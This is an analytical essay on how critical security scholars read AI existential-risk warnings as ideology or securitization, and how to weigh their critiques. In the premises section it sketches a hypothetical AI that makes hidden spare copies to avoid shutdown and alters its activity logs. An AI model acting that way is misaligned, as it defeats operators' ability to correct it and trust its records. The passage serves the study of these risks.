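# AI existential risk as ideology: the critical security studies reading and how to judge it

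## What the critics are reading, and what they mean by ideology

Several founders of computing, among them Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, worried that machines might one day escape human control. In the 2020s that worry moved from specialist writing into open letters, legislation and government reports, and some scholars of security, technology and politics criticized the warnings as ideology. These scholars ask what the warnings get wrong, whom they benefit and where they came from, and their answers often have little to do with how computers work.

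An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Loss of control here means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, though usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, and largely sets aside the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer control events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both.

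### The argument in four premises

The argument for taking active loss of control seriously has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers will build very capable general systems. One system might do research, write software and negotiate contracts as well as the best human specialists.
2. Such systems may pursue aims that nobody intended. In an experiment that *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
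3. Systems with such aims would have reason to gain power and resist correction. A system with the task of maximising a firm's revenue earns nothing once its operators switch it off, so a plan that includes spare copies on other servers serves the task better than a plan without them.
4. People would fail to stop them in time. The operators might discover the spare copies only after the system had altered its activity logs.

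The conclusion is that advanced AI carries an existential risk. For instance, humanity might survive but no longer be able to change the institutions it lives under.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, with six premises and a deadline of 2070. The first two, that such systems will become feasible and that developers will have strong incentives to build them, correspond to the first premise above. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but are still attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in this way, causing more than a trillion dollars in damage. The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. The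 sixth, a value judgement, is that this would be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument into capabilities, misalignment, power-seeking and disempowerment, which is very close to the four-premise version.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole scenario is the product of their probabilities. If a reader gives each of the four premises a probability of 80 per cent, given the earlier ones, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Lowering the third to 5 per cent reduces the product to under 3 per cent. A critic therefore needs to defeat only one premise, but has to say which one. Carlsmith's own estimate for the whole scenario was about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later, and he called it subjective and highly unstable.

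The third premise separates this worry from ordinary concern about unreliable technology. Carlsmith uses a nuclear accident as a comparison. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it, whereas a capable system with the wrong objectives would. Someone can agree that AI products fail often and harmfully and still reject this premise. Words such as "aim" and "seek" need not imply a mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant capabilities by a system's observable behavior and makes no assumption about consciousness.

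Specialists disagree about all of this. The same report describes some experts who find extinction plausible and others who think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 the report concluded that systems showed early signs of those capabilities, but below the level that loss of control would require. By August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was citing evidence that existing systems do use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. The critics are therefore entering an unresolved technical dispute, even if they choose not to address the technical questions.

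### The letter and the statement of 2023

Much of the public probably met the argument in a far shorter text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They asked whether to let machines flood people with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". They did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide. Apart from the pause, most of their requests were for fairly ordinary regulation, including new authorities, audits, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for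 safety research. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

The second text is a single 22-word sentence, published on 30 May by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta did. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion.

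Neither text contains the argument. The letter lists Carlsmith's report among a dozen works in a footnote, and the statement has no footnotes. A critic who reads only these two documents will find a conclusion, a request and a list of eminent names, so it is unsurprising that much of the criticism concerns the names. But objections to the wording, the timing or the signatories don't address the argument's four premises.

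Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* collected some objections to the May statement on the day it came out. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were in effect saying "hold me back!", which he took for a form of bluffing. DAIR had already rejected the March letter in similar terms, even though the letter's footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models that DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, wrote with Emily Bender and others. The letter's drafters evidently saw present and future harms as part of a single case, but DAIR did not agree.

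Lawmakers have since taken up the vocabulary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced systems must report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes it as a systemic risk. It also finds no clear definition in common use, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. Security scholars are interested in vague terms that have legal force, as this one does.

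### Critical security studies and securitization

Scholars in critical security studies, a branch of international relations, ask who defines a threat, whom the definition protects and what it permits. The field's best-known theory came out of a dispute in the 1990s. Scholars had traditionally understood security as a state's capacity to defend itself militarily, and a new generation wanted to extend the word to poverty, human rights and the environment. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, resisted. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an encyclopaedia-style entry on a legal theory website, their reason was that the more issues people call matters of security, the more they put the state at the centre and invite responses that escape legal and political limits. Buzan and Wæver, who became known with their colleagues as the Copenhagen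 School, proposed to study how an issue comes to count as a security issue. They set out the theory with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

The field has spread well beyond Copenhagen. *Horizon Scan* (Salter, Cohn and colleagues, 2019), a set of short commentaries for the journal *Security Dialogue*, ranges from feminist peace research to the philosophy of quantum physics. In one commentary, Annick Wibben urges her colleagues to think harder about what security might mean, "and for whom". In another, Andrew Neal credits the field with early insights into how societies construct security problems, but suspects that it is too drawn to novelty and drama. He asks whether the journal would ever publish an article that found nothing of concern. That is also a fair question to ask about any claim that a new technology has become the latest object of security politics.

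The Copenhagen School uses "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. The response to terrorism after 11 September 2001 illustrates the theory's five parts.

| Part | Meaning | Terrorism after 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | The person or body that declares the threat, usually with some authority | The United States government |
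| Referent object | The thing that the actor presents as endangered and entitled to survive | The nation and its citizens |
| Threat | The danger to that survival | Terrorist networks |
| Exceptional measures | Steps outside the normal rules | Suspension of civil rights, mass surveillance, prolonged war |
| Audience | Those who have to accept the claim before the measures gain legitimacy | Legislators and the public |

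Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet societies accept road deaths as a fact of life and handle them through ordinary policy. The Copenhagen School concludes that the number of deaths alone does not make a problem a security matter. Somebody has to claim that it is one, and an audience has to accept the claim. Until then, the claim is only a "securitizing move", which may fail.

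Calling something securitization leaves open whether the danger is real. A scholar can describe the response to the 2001 terrorist attacks as securitization without doubting that terrorists killed thousands of people. The label isn't always a criticism, either. The Copenhagen School generally prefers to return issues to normal politics, but some of its critics reply that the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve securitization. Saying that someone has securitized AI therefore only describes a way of speaking and what it may permit. Critics who think the person is also wrong need a further claim, which they usually make with the word "ideology".

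### Three senses of ideology

The word "ideology" is hard to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) opens by doubting whether its uses have any conceptual unity. The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy, usually credited with coining the word around 1800, used it to mean a science of ideas that would cure people of false consciousness. Napoleon made it a term of abuse for intellectuals who wanted to rebuild society from theory, and Marx and his successors used it for beliefs that sustain class rule.

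The philosopher Raymond Geuss sorted out much of the confusion in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). He began with a descriptive sense in which every human group has an ideology, since its members share some beliefs, attitudes and habits. In that sense AI safety researchers have one, and so do their critics, and nobody stands accused of anything. The pejorative sense is different. Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, an anthology that reprints Geuss's chapter, summarises three types of ideological distortion that Geuss distinguished. Each supports a different complaint about AI:

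- Epistemic: the belief is false or distorted. "People who fear losing control of AI have mistaken fluent text for the beginnings of a mind with plans."
- Functional: the belief serves someone's power, and it may be true. "Talk of extinction helps the largest companies to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow."
- Genetic: the belief has a tainted origin, such as a motive its holders do not recognise. "Engineers fear a superior intelligence because they belong to a milieu that ranks people by intelligence."

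Whether the first complaint is right depends on the four premises. Testing the second means looking at lobbying records, legislation and who gained from that legislation. The third requires intellectual history, and on its own it risks the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief only by its source. A reader could fully accept the second and third complaints and still expect AI systems to escape control.

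These types overlap more than the list suggests. *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson 2025) defines an epistemic critique as one that faults how people form, spread and accept a belief. Such a critique could stand even if the belief turned out to be true by luck, which brings the first type close to the third. The paper also notes that functional theorists often go beyond claiming a harmful effect and hold that an ideology exists because it supports an unjust order. Showing that some group benefits is not enough to establish that causal claim.

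The social theorist Jon Elster makes the same point in another essay in Eagleton's anthology. He argues that beliefs people hold because of their social position need not serve their interests, or those of the ruling class. In an example he takes from Marx, an individual capitalist can either lend his money at interest or invest it in production, so money and capital look interchangeable to him. He then wrongly assumes that they are interchangeable for society as a whole. Mercantilist governments based policies on this error, and in Elster's view it did not benefit the class that produced it. By the same reasoning, evidence that a belief about AI arose among wealthy technologists does not show that it benefits them, though critics often assume it does. A critic needs separate evidence for each claim, and preferably a mechanism that connects them.

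If ideology distorts the thinking of a whole society, Buchanan and Levinson ask, how did the critic escape it? One reply is that critics need only good factual information and ordinary standards of justification, applied more rigorously than usual. Buchanan and Levinson find this unsatisfactory because ideology may have corrupted the information or the standards too. They see more promise in historical cases such as the first British abolitionists, who saw through their own society's racist assumptions. In Salter and colleagues' collection, J. Peter Burgess raises a similar problem for critical security studies, arguing that every critique rests on some foundation that it shields from criticism. Questions about funding, background and interest therefore apply to the critics of AI warnings too, although none of this refutes their case.

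### Who the critics are

The literature on AI warnings as ideology or as security politics is small, and few of its contributors work in security studies. Many come from science and technology studies (the social study of how people make science and technology), AI ethics, philosophy and research on internet governance. They publish in different places and do not always cite one another. Journalists and media theorists supply some of the most quotable lines. These writers share no method, so a reader cannot assume that someone who speaks of "securitizing" AI has Buzan and Wæver's five parts in mind, or that "ideology" means the same thing from one article to the next.

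*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives the best overview of the wider dispute between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. It traces the ethics community to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies. The safety or "alignment" community grew out of mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and today consists largely of people who set out to reduce existential risk. The two groups learned different norms and in many cases have had little contact with each other. Bristow and colleagues nevertheless present the image of two opposed camps as a caricature. Both groups distrust technology companies, for example, and they support many of the same policies.

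Their list of complaints against the safety community shows how easily Geuss's three types get mixed together. Some complaints are epistemic, such as that the community believes company hype or assigns probabilities to catastrophe without evidence. Others are functional, such as the charge that talk of extinction draws money and regulators away from people whom AI already harms. The genetic ones point to a membership of affluent, highly educated white men, or to what Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call TESCREAL, an acronym for a family of movements that runs from transhumanism to longtermism. A single article may make all three kinds of complaint within a page, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the others.

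Bristow and colleagues trace much of the hostility to one factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Their critics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. This disagreement leads to others about urgency, money and regulation. It also leads to disputes about good faith, because people who think a danger is imaginary will wonder why anyone keeps warning of it.

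## How to tell an argument against the risk from an explanation of why people believe in it

Once somebody has shown that a danger is imaginary, it makes sense to ask why people warn of it. Many critics of AI warnings skip this step and discuss the motives, money or background of the people who give the warnings. Their findings may be true and worth knowing, but a reader still has to decide how much they should change an estimate of the risk.

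### Four questions for a critique

1. Which of the four premises does the critic deny? They concern capability, unintended aims, power-seeking and people's failure to intervene in time.
2. What evidence does the critic give for the denial?
3. If the critic denies no premise, what does the explanation of the belief take away? It might weaken the authority of a signatory or a survey and leave an argument as strong as it was.
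4. Would the same explanation discredit the critic?

The first question takes some care to answer, because critics rarely list their premises. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists nine premises behind the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's dismissal of existential risk, six of them implicit. Most concern standards of proof. Andreessen holds that untestable claims are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Both points set a standard for the other side to meet, but neither denies any of the four premises.

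Only one of the nine is about what AI systems would be like. Andreessen thinks it is contradictory to imagine a system capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail it. This is a real objection to holding the first two premises together, but the agent that ran to the coin's old position shows that a system can competently pursue the wrong aim, at least on a small scale.

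### What an origin can show

The genetic fallacy is to reject a belief because it came from a poor source, even though a poor source can produce a true belief. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and later experiments supported the ring. Someone commits the fallacy by arguing that machines will stay under control because engineers got their fear of runaway machines from science fiction. C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and moving straight on to explaining the mistake.

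The origins of a belief matter a good deal when a person has no other reason to hold it. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in a block of flats. One neighbour checks every room and finds no fire. Another knows that this alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast. Philosophers call the first neighbour's evidence rebutting, because it counts against the fire itself, and the second's undercutting, because it counts only against the alarm as a reason to believe in a fire. The second neighbour should return to whatever he believed before the alarm went off, but he has no reason to think the building is safer than it was yesterday.

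A debunking explanation describes how people came to hold a belief and, if correct, undercuts the belief by removing a reason to trust it. For example, if a chief executive talks about extinction from AI to impress investors, proof of that motive would undercut the executive's word. Proof that capable systems reliably accept correction would instead rebut the third premise.

An explanation of why people believe in the risk matters more when the case for it rests on their authority. Doubts about the signatories matter a great deal for the 22-word statement of May 2023, which has only their names to support it. Readers can check Carlsmith's premises regardless of who wrote them, though anyone who adopts his probabilities is still relying on his judgment. Funding can also affect which arguments exist. If one side has paid clever people for years to look for arguments and the other has not, the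 first side will probably have more plausible-sounding arguments whether or not it is right.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk of losing control of AI is serious, and then hears a warning from an expert who has nothing to gain by giving it. Such an expert would give a warning 80 per cent of the time if the risk is serious and 20 per cent of the time if it is not.

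Imagine 1,000 worlds the reader might be living in. The risk is serious in 100 of them, and the expert warns in 80 of those. It is not serious in the other 900, and the expert warns in 180 of those. The risk is therefore serious in 80 of the 260 worlds with a warning, so after a warning the reader should think there is about a 31 per cent chance that the risk is serious.

If the warning comes instead from a company that gains from giving it, the probability of a warning is still 0.8 if the risk is serious, but 0.6 if it is not, because the publicity helps the company either way. The company warns in 80 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 540 of the 900 safe ones. The risk is serious in 80 of those 620 worlds, so the warning raises the reader's estimate only from 10 to about 13 per cent.

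The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (probability of a warning if the risk is serious ÷ probability of a warning if it is not)

The expert's ratio is 4 and the company's is about 1.33. The table adds two more invented companies.

| Who warns | Probability of a warning if the risk is serious | Probability of a warning if it is not | Belief after the warning, starting from 10% |
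|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 31% |
| Company that gains from warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | about 13% |
| Company that warns whatever the facts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Company that tends to hide real dangers | 0.6 | 0.8 | about 8% |

A critic who proves the motive has therefore removed most of the testimony's weight. But proving the motive does not push the reader's belief below the 10 per cent where it started. To do that, the critic would have to show that the company is less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not, perhaps because a firm with a dangerous product would keep quiet about it. That claim needs evidence beyond the fact that warnings are profitable. A later section covers what AI companies gain from their warnings.

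Most readers hear more than one warning. Someone who hears both the expert and the company, and believes both are disinterested, ends up at 64 per cent. If that reader then learns of the company's motive, the figure should fall to about 37 per cent, because the expert's warning still counts in full. This assumes that the two reached their views independently. If the expert got the idea from the company, or both got it from the same book, the second warning adds less, perhaps nothing. Histories of how a belief spread can therefore be useful even when they uncover no bad motive, since they may show that thousands of signatures represent far fewer independent opinions.

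### How low is low enough to ignore?

Whether a reader can ignore a risk of 13 or 8 per cent depends on what is at stake. Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price is a philosopher who formerly held senior posts at two Cambridge research centres, one of which studies existential risk. In the simplest case, where a precaution is certain to work, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the disaster exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, so for the same cost, a loss a thousand times larger lowers the threshold a thousandfold.

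The principle also affects who has to prove what. Price takes an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous, while criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious wrong. His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. NASA's management was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but NASA engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. Price suggests that when eight billion lives might be at stake, a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk is the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million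 flights.

Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" and observed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms. He writes that decision-makers should filter out attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. Readers can use the third question to check whether an attack does.

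Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people managing risks usually have to work with rough expert judgement. The second is that a big enough imaginary disaster could justify forbidding almost anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price thinks this problem doesn't apply here because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His case therefore depends heavily on those claimed probabilities.

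David Thorstad (2025), a critic of longtermism, attacks this type of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, although he doesn't mention Price. He complains that longtermism's defenders often answer a request for evidence by saying that even a 1 per cent chance of enormous stakes would be enough. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas music for ever, and he would give it a probability below 10<sup>-100</sup>. Countless strong claims about the distant future exclude one another, so most of them must be extremely improbable, and anyone who wants to give a particular one a 1 per cent chance has to argue for it. Repeating the gambit also makes the conclusion far less probable, since five independent assumptions at 1 per cent each have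 a joint probability of one in ten billion.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, using illustrative numbers. He also denied that the carols are remotely as credible as the disputed hypothesis that existential risk is very high now but will soon fall and stay low for a very long time. Price doesn't need that hypothesis, since the people alive today are enough for his argument. But he does need evidence that the probability of disaster is more than trivial, so Thorstad's basic demand applies to him too.

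The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the probability estimates themselves in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and the record of small impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so in their view forecasters are guessing. They point to a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022 in which the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. An AI expert at the high end of the expert group gave an estimate at least 100 times that of a forecaster at the low end of the forecaster group.

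Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a debunking explanation. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who differs only in never giving a probability below 1 per cent, and calculate that with one common scoring method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart. If all this is right, readers should give survey averages very little weight, but that would not show that the risk is low.

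A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that numerical forecasts make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. The writer's job, disclosed at the start of the reply, is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not answer the argument. The point about the two forecasters is a better answer, because being right about ordinary progress is weak evidence of being right about very rare events.

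Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the opposite side from Price. They argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Price is discussing how probable a danger must be before people take it seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing what a government needs before it restricts AI development. A 5 per cent guess might justify paying for research and inspections but not a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They go further when they say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, but as a reader pointed out under the essay, uncertainty applies to both sides.

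### Habermas and the "existential threat argument"

*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) combines several kinds of objection by testing the warnings against Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action. According to Habermas, a person who speaks to reach an understanding with others makes three validity claims: that what they say is true, that they sincerely mean it (truthfulness), and that it fits the norms of the situation (rightness). If any of these claims fails, listeners may reject the utterance as strategic, meaning an attempt to get one's way by something other than the better argument.

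They use the term "existential threat argument" for the claim that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if nobody controls it. They focus on the version that technology leaders promote, test it against all three validity claims, and conclude that it fails each one.

On the question of truth, Westerstrand and colleagues deny the first premise and, unlike many critics, give reasons. They argue that the brain is necessary for intelligence but that nobody can explain intelligence by breaking the brain down into its parts, because intelligence also depends on meanings that people create by living in bodies and among other people. They add that language models calculate which words are likely to occur together and understand nothing. Even if they are right about understanding, loss of control requires only that a system plan and act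 effectively, and a machine might do that without understanding anything in their sense. They object to defining intelligence by behaviour because even a thermostat would then begin to look intelligent, but changing the definition would not change what a machine can do. They also accept that AI would be an existential risk if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons, though they hold the people responsible for that risk.

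Westerstrand and colleagues offer circumstantial evidence on truthfulness. Sam Altman warns about artificial general intelligence while running a company whose mission is to build it. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a pause while apparently investing in his own AI company. The British government spoke of extinction at the United Nations while pursuing a strategy to make the country an "AI superpower". Westerstrand and colleagues admit that they cannot know what anyone really believes, that they examined only some of the public statements, and that some speakers are probably sincere. Even so, their conclusion lists truthfulness among the failures. They also write as though anyone making the argument must be either ignorant or acting strategically. This leaves out well-informed people who have considered the philosophical objections and disagree with them, so the charge of insincerity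 depends on the earlier argument that the claim is false.

Sincerity is a poor guide to reliability. An enthusiast who honestly sees catastrophe everywhere would warn of danger whether or not it was real, so in the invented example above, the enthusiast's warning would be no better evidence of danger than a cynic's.

Rightness concerns what people propose to do about the danger. Westerstrand and colleagues object that the calls for regulation rest on Western legal norms and on longtermism, while poorer countries bear many of the harms of AI, including low-paid work in Kenya labelling data for OpenAI. These objections raise serious questions about who should make the rules, but a person could accept all of them without changing their estimate of how likely AI systems are to escape control.

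### Turning the explanation on the critic

Westerstrand and colleagues want attention and money to move towards the harms of existing systems, a central concern of AI ethics, the field in which they publish. By the standard they apply to Altman, this would count against them. That objection would be weak, since a researcher can recommend a subject because it is important, but some of the people they criticise could make a similar defence.

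People who take the risk seriously use the same kind of explanation. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts objections to the risk into six categories, including priorities, technical issues and ethics, and stresses the importance of understanding the "denialists' mindset". It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on technical audiences whose first reaction is "But, but, but", which he says begins as denial. Some of those listeners may well have been in denial, but their objections could still have been right.

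Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, treat all sides alike. They use the idea of "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from science and technology studies for shared visions of the future that a society hopes to reach through technology. They chose one manifesto-like text from each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, represents people who warn of extinction, Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and DAIR represents critical AI scholars. They examined each text for its vision of the future, its social values, its view of science, and how much power it leaves people to change course.

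| Text | What it predicts | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity | A global "off switch" for its development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Technology and free markets bring abundance | Regulation, which would only get in the way |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | AI entrenches existing inequality | Community-led resistance and a redistribution of power |

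Oldenburg and Papyshev find all three deterministic, including DAIR, which explicitly rejects determinism. Each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the one remedy it recommends, and in their view this leaves policymakers with fewer options. Their evidence is thin, since they read only one text per group and call the result a snapshot. "Deterministic" also seems too strong. A doctor who says a wound will become infected unless someone cleans it is making a conditional prediction, and MIRI and DAIR are doing much the same. The method is still useful because it holds each group to the same standard. If narrowing the options counts against people who warn of extinction, it also counts against DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not investigate which of the predictions is correct, so their analysis neither supports nor undermines any of the four premises.

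The fourth question may not weaken both sides equally. A company with billions in sales at stake may have a stronger motive than a professor hoping for a grant, and the same kind of explanation would then give readers more reason to discount the company's claims than the professor's. A reader can apply the same calculation to a critic as to a company, by estimating how likely the critic would be to dismiss the risk if it were serious and how likely if it were not.

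Oldenburg and Papyshev's proposal depends on one of the disputed premises. They want governments to judge AI by its observable consequences and to correct policies as evidence comes in. They acknowledge the objection that some catastrophes might offer nothing to observe until it is too late. They reply that most AI failures today are visible and repeated, and that nuclear safety improved through accidents and near misses. But they leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds. If it doesn't, people might not get a second chance to correct the policy, as the fourth premise implies.

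## Reading extinction warnings as security claims

Scholars who use securitization theory usually start from a particular text, such as a speech or an open letter. They use the theory's five parts to ask who is warning whom, on whose behalf, and what they are requesting. The answers are fairly obvious for terrorism after 2001, but warnings about AI are harder to classify and require several judgement calls.

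### The extinction statement, step by step

In the textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson trace the approach to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use words to act as well as to describe. Someone who writes "I leave my watch to my brother" in a will is giving the watch away, and nobody asks whether the sentence is true. Ole Wæver argued that leaders also act by speaking when they call a development a security problem, because they are claiming a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

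An analysis of the 22-word statement of May 2023 might go as follows.

1. Choose the texts. The analyst can take the sentence alone or add the preamble, the press release and what the signatories said elsewhere. The sentence alone is so short that the analyst has to infer most of the answers.
2. Identify the actor. The Center for AI Safety published the statement, but its authority came from the signatories. The analyst has to decide whether professors and chief executives count as one actor, since the executives also control the technology they were warning about.
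3. Identify the referent object. The sentence doesn't name one, though "extinction" implies humanity.
4. Identify the threat. It is AI, but the sentence gives no mechanism and no enemy. Loss of control would fit, and so would terrorists using AI to design a virus.
5. Identify the measures. The signatories asked for "a global priority" and nothing more specific. Only the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war hints at anything exceptional.
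6. Identify the audience. This was presumably governments and the public.
7. Ask whether the audience accepted the claim.

The last step, winning the audience's acceptance, is the hardest. Baele and Thomson count a securitizing move as successful only if the audience accepts both the threat and the extraordinary measures, and they say success also depends on conditions such as the speaker's legitimacy. Some governments adopted the warning's language. The British government spoke of extinction at the United Nations, and lawmakers in California and Europe wrote loss of control into their rules. But the measures were more ordinary. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Drug and aircraft makers already have similar duties, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025)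 point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

By the theory's standard, the statement was at most a partial success, because governments repeated the warning but mostly responded with normal politics. It is also hard to know how much it contributed, since European lawmakers were working on AI regulation well before May 2023.

Much of the statement's force comes from the comparison with nuclear war, which is also common in the academic literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early governance of a new technology, military strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Because the lessons vary so much, someone who accepts the comparison could favor reactor-style inspections or a stockpile that deters rivals. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's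 Center for International Security and Cooperation, rejects the comparison with nuclear war as misleadingly simple and warns that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter as a closer parallel. This objection concerns how the signatories described the danger, which could still be serious.

### Threat language and risk language

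Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 "speech acts" from the United States in this way. The texts came from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", starting from a list based on the theory and adding codes after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

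They mainly distinguish two ways of making something a security issue. A speaker who uses threat language points to a direct danger to survival, often from an identifiable enemy, and so justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. A speaker who uses risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. Both differ from normal politics, in which people trade an issue off against other goods. For example, "the virus is attacking us, close the borders" is threat language about pandemics, and "crowded farms make outbreaks likelier, so inspect them" is risk language.

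The language of government texts varied by institution. In Biden's executive order, risk accounted for 42 per cent of codings, regulation for 20 per cent and militarization for under 2 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for about 11 per cent and regulation for 3 per cent, and there were 696 references to China. Two of the 25 texts, including a State Department speech from September 2024, fitted neither type and treated AI as normal politics.

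Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, which seems plausible. They also consider whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from the first Trump administration and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call this inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order used mostly risk language. Subject matter may also explain some of the pattern. The text with the highest share of militarization, at 44 per cent, was a congressional research report titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, whose subject made military topics hard to avoid.

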